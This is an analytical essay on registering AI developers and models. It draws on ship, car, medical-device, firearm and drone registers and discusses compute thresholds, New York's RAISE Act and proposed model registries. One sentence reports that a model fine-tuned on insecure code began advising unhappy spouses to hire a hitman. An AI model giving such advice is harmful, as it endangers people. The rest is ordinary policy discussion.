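A false flag also exposes a ship to boarding. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* explains that a falsely flagged ship is stateless, so it lacks the protection international law gives properly registered ships. On 1 December 2026, an EU naval force boarded the tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it had no nationality. The law of the sea allows warships to board a ship reasonably suspected of being stateless, but governments disagree about what they may do with the ship afterwards.

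Many owners have responded by properly registering their tankers in Russia. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air counted 107 tankers that have moved to the Russian flag since the start of 2025, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched*. Of these, 93 were already under sanctions, and more than half of the 93 had sailed under false flags before switching. These registrations are genuine, but the government responsible for supervising the tankers wants their oil to keep moving. A registry of AI models could have the same problem if developers could choose which country's registry to join.

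Under the IMO's April 2026 guidelines, registries should check owners more carefully, but the guidelines are not binding. Port Technology's *IMO adopts guidelines to tackle false flag operations* points out that no other international framework for registering ships is binding either.

### Finding the driver

A speed camera photographs a number plate, and the vehicle register links the plate to a keeper. But the keeper may have been at home while her son was driving, so police need some way to get from the keeper to the driver.

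In Britain, under section 172 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, set out in *Part VII Miscellaneous and General*, the police can require a vehicle's keeper to say who was driving, usually within 28 days of a written notice. Anyone else with useful information must also provide it if asked. If a keeper names her son as the driver, she has met her duty and the police can pursue him for speeding. If she doesn't reply, she commits a separate offence.

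Prosecutors who want a speeding conviction still have to prove who drove, because section 172 does not presume that it was the keeper. The rule works because failing to name the driver carries six penalty points and a fine of up to £1,000, while a typical speeding ticket carries three points and a £100 fine. A guilty keeper is therefore usually better off admitting to the speeding.

Keepers have a defence if they did not know who was driving and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. Casemine's *Atkinson v. Director of Public Prosecutions* describes a keeper who told the police that a prospective buyer had taken her scooter for a test ride and left no details. They prosecuted her anyway, and the court had to consider how far the defence went. A company with no record of who used the vehicle must also show that keeping no record was reasonable, which pushes companies to keep a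 list of their drivers.

Two British motorists argued that the duty to name the driver violated their right not to incriminate themselves. In *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the law directly compelled them to answer, but found no violation. The judges thought people who choose to keep and drive cars accept certain responsibilities, and that the question was narrow.

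When a red-light camera in New York City catches a car, the owner is liable for a civil penalty, typically $50, even if someone else was driving with permission. The owner can then sue the driver to get the money back. There are exceptions for stolen cars, and a rental company can pass liability to the customer by supplying the customer's details.

This is cheap to administer because nobody has to find the driver. But since the city doesn't know who drove, the penalty adds no points to anyone's licence, and a dangerous driver with enough money can pay each time and keep driving the same way. Britain's approach takes more work but can eventually get the driver banned.

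Like a car's keeper, a company that rents out computing power or runs AI agents for its customers can find out who was using its machines more easily than the police can. Section 172 suggests that a registry doesn't need to list every user if the people it lists must keep records and answer questions.

### Registering both the company and the device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires records of both medical devices and the establishments that make, distribute or import them, as Hadfield mentions in her history of registration. If a batch of pacemakers fails, the cause may be a poor design or a contaminated factory, and the agency needs to be able to investigate either.

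Part 807 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company that owns or operates an establishment, such as a factory or a sterilisation plant, to register it every year and, in most cases, list the devices it handles there. If inspectors find that a steriliser doesn't work, the FDA can look up which products went through the plant. It can also look up where a product was made if doctors report a fault.

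A medical device listing describes a type of product, so 50,000 identical thermometers need only one listing. This makes it a closer precedent for registering an AI model than a plane or ship registration, which describes a single object. The comparison is weaker once the product leaves the factory, because anyone who holds a model's weights can make perfect copies of the model, while a hospital can't do the same with a thermometer it buys.

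Neither record means that the FDA thinks a device is safe. Many devices need clearance or approval through a separate process, while many low-risk ones can go on sale without either. Under the regulations, suggesting that registration amounts to official approval is misleading, and a device sold with that claim counts as "misbranded".

An unlisted device is misbranded too, however well it works. The government can ask a court to seize it, and Congress told courts to follow the procedure for ships as closely as possible, so the defendant in these lawsuits is the goods themselves. In 1963 the FDA seized electrical "E-meters" from the Church of Scientology over claims about their medical benefits, and the case was named *United States v. An Article or Device … "Hubbard Electrometer"*. Seizure keeps a product away from patients even when its maker is abroad or has gone out of business. Prosecutors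 can also charge the people responsible for selling it.

The European Union has a similar double registration in EUDAMED, its medical-device database. Manufacturers and importers register as companies and receive a number, and manufacturers then register each type of device. EUDAMED was supposed to be ready in 2020, but the first four of its six modules became mandatory only on 28 May 2026. They cover companies, devices, certificates issued by independent assessors, and market surveillance by national authorities. The modules for clinical studies and for reporting serious incidents were not in that group, so companies had to register before the EU had a complete central system for reporting problems with their products.

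### Canada's long-gun registry

A government can control guns by licensing the person, perhaps after a background check and a safety course, or by registering the weapon. Canada did both for rifles and shotguns, but later stopped registering them and kept the licences.

Canada had registered handguns since 1934. Under the Firearms Act of 1995, owners of long guns needed a licence from 2001 and had to register each gun by 2003. Supporters argued that registration would help police trace guns, know which weapons a house might contain, and collect all of them if the owner lost the licence. Opponents replied that criminals would not register their guns, so the register would mostly list those of farmers and hunters.

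In 1995 the government forecast that the whole programme would cost about C$119 million, of which fees would cover all but C$2 million. Sheila Fraser, the Auditor General, reported in 2002 that the cost would exceed C$1 billion by 2005. That figure includes licensing, although critics often quote it as the cost of the long-gun registry alone. By 2010 most of the money had been spent, and an evaluation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police estimated that ending long-gun registration would save less than C$4 million a year. The high cost, though a good reason not to create the registry, was therefore a much weaker reason to close it.

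Parliament abolished the registry in April 2012 and ordered the destruction of its records, which covered about seven million guns. Quebec wanted the records for its own residents but lost five to four in the Supreme Court of Canada in 2015. Quebec opened its own registry in 2018. In the rest of Canada, owners of ordinary long guns still need a licence but do not register each gun. Since 2022, anyone who sells or gives away a long gun must first confirm with federal officials that the recipient's licence is valid.

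Researchers disagree about whether the 1995 law saved lives. Étienne Blais, Marie-Pier Gagné and Isabelle Linteau (2011) combined provincial homicide figures from 1974 to 2004, adjusted for social and economic conditions, and found that gun homicides fell after the law. In *Canadian Firearms Legislation and Effects on Homicide 1974 to 2008* (2012), Caillin Langmann applied three statistical methods to national figures up to 2008 and found no beneficial effect from the law, the start of licensing in 2001 or the registration of long guns in 2003. Samara McPhedran and Gary Mauser (2013) looked only at women killed with guns, since supporters had expected the law to help women in particular, and found little evidence that it had changed the existing trend.

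These studies' findings differ partly because gun homicides had been falling for years before the law. Researchers have to estimate how far they would have fallen without the law, and reasonable choices about the earlier trend, the control variables and the law's start date can change the result. The registry's own effect is even harder to assess, because licensing began only two years earlier under the same Act, and the data used by Blais and her colleagues end soon after the deadline for registering long guns.

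Abolishing Canada's long-gun registry did not clearly show its effect either, because gun homicides rose after 2013 but much of the increase involved handguns, which owners still had to register. The studies do not establish that registering long guns reduced homicide, though they cannot rule out a small effect. Since Canada already licensed gun owners, the registry needed to provide enough extra benefit to justify millions more entries. A registry that listed individual AI agents as well as the companies running them would also need to justify its additional entries.

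### Entries, duties and sanctions compared

The table brings together the registers of machines and products described so far.

| Regime | Entry | Duty-bearer | Sanction target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, US | Each aircraft | Owner | The person at fault; the aircraft, through a lien, forfeiture or loss of registration |
| Recreational drones, US | The flyer | Flyer | Flyer |
| Part 107 drones, US | Each drone | Owner | Owner or flyer |
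| Drones, EU | The operator, and each certified drone | Operator; owner of a certified drone | The person at fault, under national rules |
| Drones, UK | The operator | Operator | Operator or flyer |
| Merchant ships | Each ship, with separate numbers for its owner and managing company | Owner | Owner or operator; the ship, through arrest or forfeiture |
| Cars, UK | Each car | Registered keeper | Keeper, or the driver once identified; the car, through clamping or impounding |
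| Cars caught by red-light cameras, New York City | Each car | Owner | Owner |
| Medical devices, US | Each establishment and each type of device | Owner or operator of the establishment | The company and responsible individuals; the devices, through seizure |
| Medical devices, EU | Each company and each type of device | Manufacturer; importers also register themselves | The company, under national rules; the devices, through withdrawal from sale |
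| Long guns, Canada, 2003–2012 | Each gun, alongside the owner's licence | Gun owner | Gun owner; the gun, through seizure |

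## The case for registering developers

A registry of the developers of the most advanced AI systems would be short. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten American firms build such systems, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, argue that a law on the risks of advanced AI should apply to these companies regardless of a particular model's features or what a customer does with it.

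They prefer to decide which developers the law covers by how much each company spends on AI research. They don't propose a registry as such, but a registry of developers fits this approach well, because officials who regulate companies need to know which companies there are. They leave open how strict the rules should be, with options that range from publishing safety information to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face.

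### Risks that come from the whole company

Some of the dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe don't come from any model. A developer might discover a much better way to train models and guard the secret so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models. It might fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages its safety systems. Or it might quietly abolish its internal checks against theft and sabotage. Even an extremely strict rule about models could fail to cover any of these dangers.

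Other dangers come from how a company uses its models, or from several models together. Suppose a developer's most capable agent has no secret information about making biological weapons, but the developer also keeps a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a safety test, but someone with access to both could get the information from the weaker model and use the agent for planning. A hundred small models running in parallel might be as dangerous as a single large one, even if each took little computing power to train. If a developer uses a powerful model in-house to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the developer's staff, trading strategies and other software.

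American law regulates banks and insurers mainly by company, and drugs mainly by product. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to what can go wrong after a sale. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a pill will not usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after selling it. Drug development also changes little from year to year. They think AI is more like banking, because people keep finding new ways to trick a widely used AI service into misbehaving, and the developer has to keep watching for them.

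This comparison works best for a model that the developer runs on its own servers. It is weaker for a model whose weights the developer has published, because the developer can no longer monitor or repair the copies, so the model is rather like a pill that has left the factory. Regulators can also register both companies and products, as the United States and Europe do for medical devices. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and would keep rules about models but give them a smaller role.

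Companies also change more slowly than models, which makes them easier to list. A registry of models needs a rule for when a model counts as new, and developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them and connect them to other software. Requiring a new filing after every small adjustment would be absurd, but a looser rule might miss an important one. If the law covers the company, officials can ask it to report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or offering to customers. Between reports, the company would have to disclose any big decision likely to make its systems much more capable or more dangerous, whether or not it called the result a new model.

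That would end arguments over what a "new model" is, but someone would still have to judge which decisions are big enough to disclose. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that detecting and measuring new capabilities would remain difficult, but argue that a law should not add difficulties over definitions to this unavoidable one.

### A spending test

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a test that would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on work towards broadly capable models would count, so an insurer that builds software for sorting claims would not be covered. They suggest that a legislature could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute.

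A high spending threshold exempts small companies and lets a government concentrate its few technical experts on the developers that matter most. Legislators can also follow changes in company budgets more easily than changes in training methods, so they will probably need to revise the threshold less often.

A developer might try to avoid the test by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic. Judges sometimes hold owners responsible for what their companies do, bankruptcy courts can pool the assets of related firms, and bank regulators look at who controls whom. A sudden reorganisation would also be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier.

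Honest companies might have more trouble than this suggests. If a developer trains models and serves customers in the same data centre, it has to decide how much of the bill is research. The phrase "plans to spend" also depends on a budget that outsiders may never see. Accountants divide shared costs every day, but a spending test still leaves room for arguments about measurement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous capabilities may become cheap. If a company spending $20 million could train a model that helps people make biological weapons, a registry of billion-dollar developers would not include that company. They concede that rules for large companies might then be inadequate, but think they would still be necessary because frontier firms would be the first to encounter new kinds of risk. They admit that they have no very good answer for how to regulate everyone else.

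### Disputes over counting compute

Most American proposals have used training compute to decide which models to cover. The best-known, California's SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above this line especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters mostly defended the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

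Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained to reason about a question before answering. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that could beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the California bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects, and it was probably below the bill's threshold too.

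These models get better answers by using more **inference compute**, the computation they do while working on a question. A threshold for training compute does not count it, so the same weights can become more capable when a customer pays for more thinking time, with no change in the model's legal status.

The evidence about o1-mini is suggestive but indirect. OpenAI had not disclosed the training compute, and outsiders did not know whether even the full-size o1 and o3 had crossed 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan rely partly on research from Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, that put o1-mini at about 100 billion weights, and they warn that this figure may be wrong. The number of weights is also only one factor in how much computation a training run needs.

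Deciding which computation to count has also become harder. When lawmakers first considered compute thresholds, about 99 percent of the computation usually went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. By 2025, industry observers thought 10 to 20 percent went into later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic training data for new ones, and it isn't clear whether the computation behind that data belongs in the total.

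Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 operations for pretraining and 1.5×10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9.5×10^25, just under the threshold. If the 10^25 operations it used to write synthetic data also count, the total becomes 1.05×10^26, and the model is over it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several more questions of this kind:

- When a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, does the wasted computation count?
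- Does a failed experiment count if it left the model no better?
- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, is all of that use training?
- If a large model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer builds a small model with it, should the law treat the small model as large?

A legislature could answer all these questions, but states might answer them differently. Two laws with the same threshold would then cover different models. Developers would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them under the threshold, and officials would have to audit training runs to catch them.

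The opposite problem is that a fixed threshold will eventually cover too much. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26 operations, including many that are far from the frontier. To limit this, SB 1047 added a second condition, that the compute must have cost more than $100 million.

### The defence of compute thresholds

In an early defence of thresholds published in 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended compute as a first filter to identify models that officials should examine more closely. Supporters of thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger. The closer examination would determine what precautions a developer must take. A mistaken threshold does less harm if crossing it leads only to a form and some questions than if it leads to a ban.

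The other possible tests have serious problems too. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, compares definitions based on compute, capabilities and risk. Capabilities are closer to what the public cares about, but good tests of them are hard to design, and a developer usually can't run them until it has finished training. Risk is even harder to measure. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so it knows before it starts whether the law will apply, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards.

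Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a law applied only to models with known dangerous capabilities, a developer could avoid it by not looking for them. Governments currently depend on developers for much of the research into these capabilities, so it would be foolish to punish them for finding any. This supports a compute test, which gives developers no reason to avoid looking. A spending test has the same advantage.

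Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that better training methods could let dangerous models fall below the threshold. They cite American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the Clinton administration had to revise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls did little good.

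Regulators could revise a threshold for AI, but this can be slow. Bullock and colleagues estimate that an ordinary change to a federal regulation takes several months to several years, though agencies can sometimes go faster. A law could also give officials a second way to cover a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can also designate one that used less. An early draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, a test that o1-mini might have met.

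Bullock and colleagues call training compute straightforward to measure, while Ball and Ramakrishnan expect endless arguments about it. The difficulty probably depends on the model. A model trained with 5×10^26 operations is over New York's threshold on any reasonable way of counting. For a model trained with about 10^26, like the example above, the result could depend on the rules on synthetic data.

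A compute threshold would leave o1-mini out of a registry of models. This is a serious gap, because o1-mini is a capable model. A registry of developers would still include OpenAI, however many small models it released, as long as it had trained one model above the threshold and met the other conditions. The threshold would fail only if a company built dangerous models without ever training one above 10^26 operations.

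To settle the dispute, researchers would need the training compute of many models, counted in the same way, and their results on the same tests of dangerous capabilities. They should then identify small models that match large ones and check who made them. If the makers are nearly always companies that have also trained large models, a compute threshold can still work for registering developers, even if it has become a poor guide to individual models, but it can't if newcomers are matching large models with much less compute. The examples in both papers come from 2024 and early 2025, which makes them old for this field, and better evidence would require developers to disclose figures they have often kept private.

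### New York's register of developers

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* combines a compute test with a revenue test. Under section 1420 of the General Business Law, a person or company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model intended to use more than 10^26 operations in total, even if it never finishes the run. A frontier developer must register only if it also meets the $500 million revenue test, which makes it a "large frontier developer."

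The Act also settles one dispute about counting, because its total includes reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning. It does not mention synthetic data or failed runs. The state office in charge can make rules, which might deal with these questions before a developer and the state argue about them in court.

The revenue test was a late addition. The first version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, defined a "large developer" as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It was closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind, because it was based on spending. It also covered some smaller models made by **distillation**, which uses a large model or its answers to train a small one of similar ability.

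Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought the Act closer to California's SB 53, and she signed them in March 2026. The final definition omits the distillation clause.

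Section 1428 contains the registration rules, and the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) reproduces it. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement, which must include:

- its name and any other names under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of every office it has in New York;
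- its significant owners;
- a main contact and two substitutes, to deal with inquiries from officials.

If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the past five years. A beneficial owner is a person who enjoys the benefits of ownership, even if the shares are in another name. The American aircraft register still lacks this information, which is one reason drug traffickers have found it useful.

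For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50 percent, so most would have no one to list. Federal securities law already narrows this gap by requiring people who acquire more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their holdings. It is harder to tell which rule covers a developer wholly owned by a listed company. The developer is privately held and its parent is publicly traded, so both rules seem to apply.

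The required list includes nothing about AI models, not even their names or training compute, although the office may ask for more. New York's register is therefore almost purely a registry of developers. It identifies the large developers and their owners, and other parts of the Act require those developers to provide information about their models.

Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". They also share the full cost of administering the Act. Perhaps ten companies will pay, so each share could be large, but the office will not have to rely on fees as small as the FAA's $5. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

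The office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Marc Gilman, the Act's deputy director, was the office's first full-time hire, with more staff due in the following weeks and months. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it.

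To register, a company sets up access to the portal, confirms that the person filing has authority to act for it and submits the statement. Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. According to National Law Review, the department's guidance gives them 30 days after the end of each quarter to send the state a summary.

These summaries address one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's main worries, because they can reveal what a company is doing with a model it has never released. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The required topics do not include the theft of training methods. Under the heading that covers stolen weights, a theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only once it has led to death or injury, which may be later than the state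 would want to learn of it.

The problem of deciding when a model is new also remains. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The Act does not define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what qualifies, so two companies could make similar changes and reach different conclusions.

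California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same compute and revenue tests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws also require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers. The wording of the New York and California tests no longer conflicts, but officials in the two states could still disagree about which operations to count.

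### "Developer", "owner" and "large frontier model"

Section 1428 is inconsistent about whom it binds. The opening rule applies to a "large frontier developer", which section 1420 defines. The paragraph on shareholders begins with the developer, but then mentions former shareholders of "such owner or its predecessors" and requires "such owner" to file a list if it is publicly traded. The section does not mention an owner earlier. "Owner" most likely means the developer, but one company can train a model and another can own it, as would happen if Lab sold Buyer all its rights.

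If Lab sold its model to Buyer, Lab would have to renew its statement because the model's ownership had changed. Buyer would not have to register, because it has not trained anything and so is not a frontier developer under the definitions in section 1420. The state would learn that the model had a new owner, but the new owner would not be on the register. It is also unclear whether Lab would transfer "ownership of the frontier model" if it sold one copy of the weights and kept the original.

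The penalty provision uses yet another term, "large frontier model". It applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates one without a current disclosure. Section 1420 defines a frontier model and a large frontier developer, but not a large frontier model. On their own, these words could cover a hospital in Buffalo that runs a copy of an unregistered model. But the provision refers to a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. A court would therefore probably not penalize the hospital, though clearer drafting would have removed the doubt.

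### A newcomer with no revenue

A company founded by well-known researchers might raise $3 billion, spend half of it in its first year, and train a model with 2×10^26 operations before it has any customers. The rules that apply to it would depend heavily on which test the legislature had chosen.

| Test | What it measures | The newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | More than $1 billion a year on general AI research, spent or planned | Covered |
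| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million | Covered, if the compute cost enough |
| RAISE Act as first signed | At least one frontier model, and more than $100 million spent on compute for training such models | Covered, if the compute cost enough |
| RAISE Act as amended, and SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and group revenue above $500 million in the previous year | A frontier developer, but not a large one |

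In New York, the newcomer must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risks. Before releasing the model, it must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. It does not have to register, publish a safety framework or tell the state about internal risks. The attorney general's power to seek penalties under section 1427 covers only large developers, so the Act provides little way to enforce even the newcomer's lighter duties.

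The gap is widest if the company never releases its model. It then has no transparency report to publish, and if it has no revenue, it files no quarterly summaries. It could use the model to design better models for years, and the state might hear from it only after a serious incident. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such internal use one of the main reasons to regulate companies.

There are reasonable arguments for a revenue test. Revenue is easier to verify than research spending, and a company that earns $500 million can afford a compliance department. A developer with many paying customers can also do more harm through a faulty product than one with none. But startups need protection from paperwork because they are short of money, and this one has $3 billion. A legislature could cover it by requiring any frontier developer that meets either a revenue or a spending threshold to register.

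The Act adds to the newcomer's revenue that of any company that controls it or is under common control with it, so a research subsidiary of a large technology firm would have to register at once. The Act does not count the revenue of a technology firm that buys a minority stake without gaining control, even if that firm supplies most of the newcomer's funding.

### A foreign developer with no American office

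Suppose a company in Singapore earns $2 billion a year, trains a model above the threshold and offers it to New Yorkers through a website. It has no office, staff or bank account in the United States. The RAISE Act still applies, because it covers models that are deployed or operating even partly in New York. The revenue test counts revenue from anywhere, so the company must register even if it earns very little in the state.

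The company could truthfully state on its disclosure form that it has no New York offices. Its contact person must handle inquiries from officials, but section 1428 does not require anyone in New York to accept court papers. Registered companies must usually name someone to do this, and the requirement would be most useful for a company with no office in the state. Without it, an injured customer could find the company on the published list and still not know where to send a lawsuit.

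If the company refuses to register, New York may struggle to collect a fine from it. Officials would have more influence if the company had paying customers in the state or relied on an American cloud provider than if it only published its weights for anyone to download. They would also have trouble proving that it is required to register, since its accounts and training records are abroad. A spending test would be no easier to enforce, because the company's research budget is also abroad.

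A laboratory run directly by a foreign government may not have to register, because the Act's definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies and other bodies, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert".

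## The case for registering models

Officials can learn from New York's register who the large AI developers are, but not which models they have built or what those models can do. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that developers should have to supply this information. They wanted governments to register any model somewhat more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

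The three authors started from the premise that a government can't regulate models it doesn't know about. In 2023 even the leading companies could only guess what their rivals were building. They also thought it undemocratic for executives who answer to shareholders to decide alone how fast the technology spreads and what tests a model needs before release.

Hadfield restated the proposal in 2026 and explained why AI models are harder for regulators to examine than other products. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, or take a medical device apart, and published science helps predict how either will behave. The most advanced models stay on company servers, and universities can't afford to build their own.

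Inspecting a model's weights would not help much either, because nobody can yet interpret them well enough to predict what it will do. Hadfield gives the example of a publicly available model that researchers fine-tuned on insecure code. It became good at writing insecure code, as they might have expected, but it also began advising people who were unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman.

### Disclosure without a pass mark

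Under the 2023 proposal, a developer would describe its model to the registry but keep the weights and training data, so a thief who broke into the registry could not steal the model. Hadfield and colleagues suggested that the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the American registry at first, perhaps under existing export-control law.

Registration would not require a model to pass a test, partly because experts disagree about the dangers. Hadfield points out that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, think AI could threaten humanity's existence, while LeCun finds the idea ridiculous. A government can ask developers what they have built before it knows who is right, and their answers might help it decide.

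Hadfield's threshold follows the same reasoning. She would set it just above the largest model that officials know about, because they lack knowledge of anything larger. She does not claim that models become dangerous at that size, so finding that many models above the threshold are harmless would not be an objection to it. But officials would have to keep raising it, as they would any fixed threshold.

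Disclosure is weak because a developer can report only what it knows. If it never tested whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, it could truthfully leave that part of the form blank. Confidentiality makes honest testing a little safer, since a bad result would not reach the newspapers. However, the risk of suspension still discourages testing, just as a law based on known capabilities would.

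### The detailed design

McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, worked the idea out in detail in 2024. A model would qualify for their registry if it met any one of these tests:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens, which are words or pieces of words in the case of text;
- it uses at least 10^12 of its weights at a time when running;
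- its training used at least 10^23 operations, and it either learned mainly from data about a high-risk field or has demonstrably made dangerous work in that field easier.

The high-risk fields include biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ability of an AI system to copy or improve itself. The last test's threshold is a thousand times lower than the first's, so it could cover a small protein-design model that New York's law does not.

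An entry would include the model's size, compute, general architecture, hardware and intended uses, and whether the developer had published its weights, data or code. It would also describe the developer's security, the results of any tests the developer had run, and how the developer monitors for problems after release. Figures for size and compute would need to be accurate only to within 10 percent. McKernon and colleagues would leave out the source of the training data at first, because they expected developers to resist strongly, but Hadfield's 2026 version would include it.

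McKernon and colleagues reject licensing for now because a licence needs a standard, and they think nobody yet understands AI safety well enough to write a reliable one. A bad standard could delay useful models and give the public false confidence in dangerous ones. They expect that a government might later use the registry to introduce licences or compulsory tests. Developers could reasonably worry about this, although McKernon and colleagues deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation.

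### The buyer's duty to check

The 2023 proposal would make it unlawful for anyone, including individuals and government bodies, to use a model that should be registered but isn't. Hadfield's later version limits the penalties to commercial buyers. McKernon and colleagues would keep small fines for individuals, but think prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would waste officials' time. They expect the rule to work best on companies that build AI into their products, such as phone makers and search engines.

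McKernon and colleagues treat this restriction on use as the main way to enforce registration, with fines on developers as a backup. Fines require the state to find offenders, and they cite America's tax agency to show how a shortage of auditors can limit enforcement. If buyers must check that a model is registered, thousands of companies help find offenders. The rule can also put pressure on a foreign developer that has no American office to fine, because its American customers would have to stop paying it.

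A buyer may still have trouble telling whether a model missing from the public list is illegal or just too small to need registering. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to promise in their contracts that a model is either registered or exempt. This would usually satisfy a large company with lawyers, but somebody who downloads weights from a website may get no such promise. The registry could help by letting developers of smaller models file a short statement that their models are exempt.

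The same duty would make a suspension effective. Suppose one developer discovers that its model can help people attack power grids, and reports this to the registry. Officials might suspect that a rival's model has the same ability, even though the rival has never tested for it. Without seizing any computers, they could suspend the rival's entry while they investigated, and commercial buyers would then have to stop using the model. But this would disrupt the business of a developer that may have done nothing wrong, and the businesses of its customers.

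### What a check at each call would need

Many businesses use a model through an **API** (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests, or "calls", to the developer's servers. An insurer might use Lab's model this way to sort claims. Hadfield suggests that software might check a model's registration at every call, but leaves the technical design open.

The insurer's software first needs an identifier for the model. McKernon and colleagues would give every registered model a unique identifier in a searchable public database. A product name would be too vague, because the lab might keep the same name through dozens of updates.

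The registry must then connect the identifier to particular weights. Lab could calculate a **hash**, a short code derived from the weights file that changes if even one weight changes. A company that had downloaded the weights could recalculate the hash and compare it with the registry's. The insurer can't do this because the weights are on Lab's servers. For the insurer, Lab could send a digitally signed statement with each answer, naming the version that produced it. A false statement would be good evidence of fraud, but the insurer would still need an inspector or special hardware to detect that it was false.

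Hashes can also be too sensitive. If Lab stores the same weights with fewer decimal places to save memory, the hash changes even though the model may behave almost identically. The model's registry entry would therefore need to list a hash for each file that Lab uses.

The insurer's software also needs to check whether the entry is valid or suspended. If it queried the registry at every call, the registry's computers would receive enormous traffic and the government could see how often each company used AI. It would be better for the registry to issue the lab a signed statement that the entry is valid for the next hour, which the lab would attach to its answers. An insurer making 10,000 calls an hour would then cause the registry no extra work, and a suspension would take effect within an hour.

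McKernon and colleagues compare their certificates to those that web browsers use to check a website's identity. The last part of the design, what to do when the status service doesn't respond, has been a problem for browsers. Many loaded the site anyway, so an attacker could get around the check by blocking the response. If the insurer's software instead stopped whenever it got no response, a fault in a government computer could halt every business that relied on a registered model.

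A compromise would be to accept the last valid statement for another day during an outage. This would delay some suspensions by up to a day, and officials would have to decide whether that was too long. Models that run on a phone need a longer allowance, because the phone may be offline for a week.

Such a check is feasible, but it mainly helps buyers who want to obey the law. Anyone with the weights can delete the check from their own software, and it is harder to decide who should register a modified copy.

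### China's registers

China has the largest working example, although its entries mostly describe algorithms and services, not weights. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes rules in force since March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose short videos. If a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", its provider must file the algorithm and carry out a security assessment.

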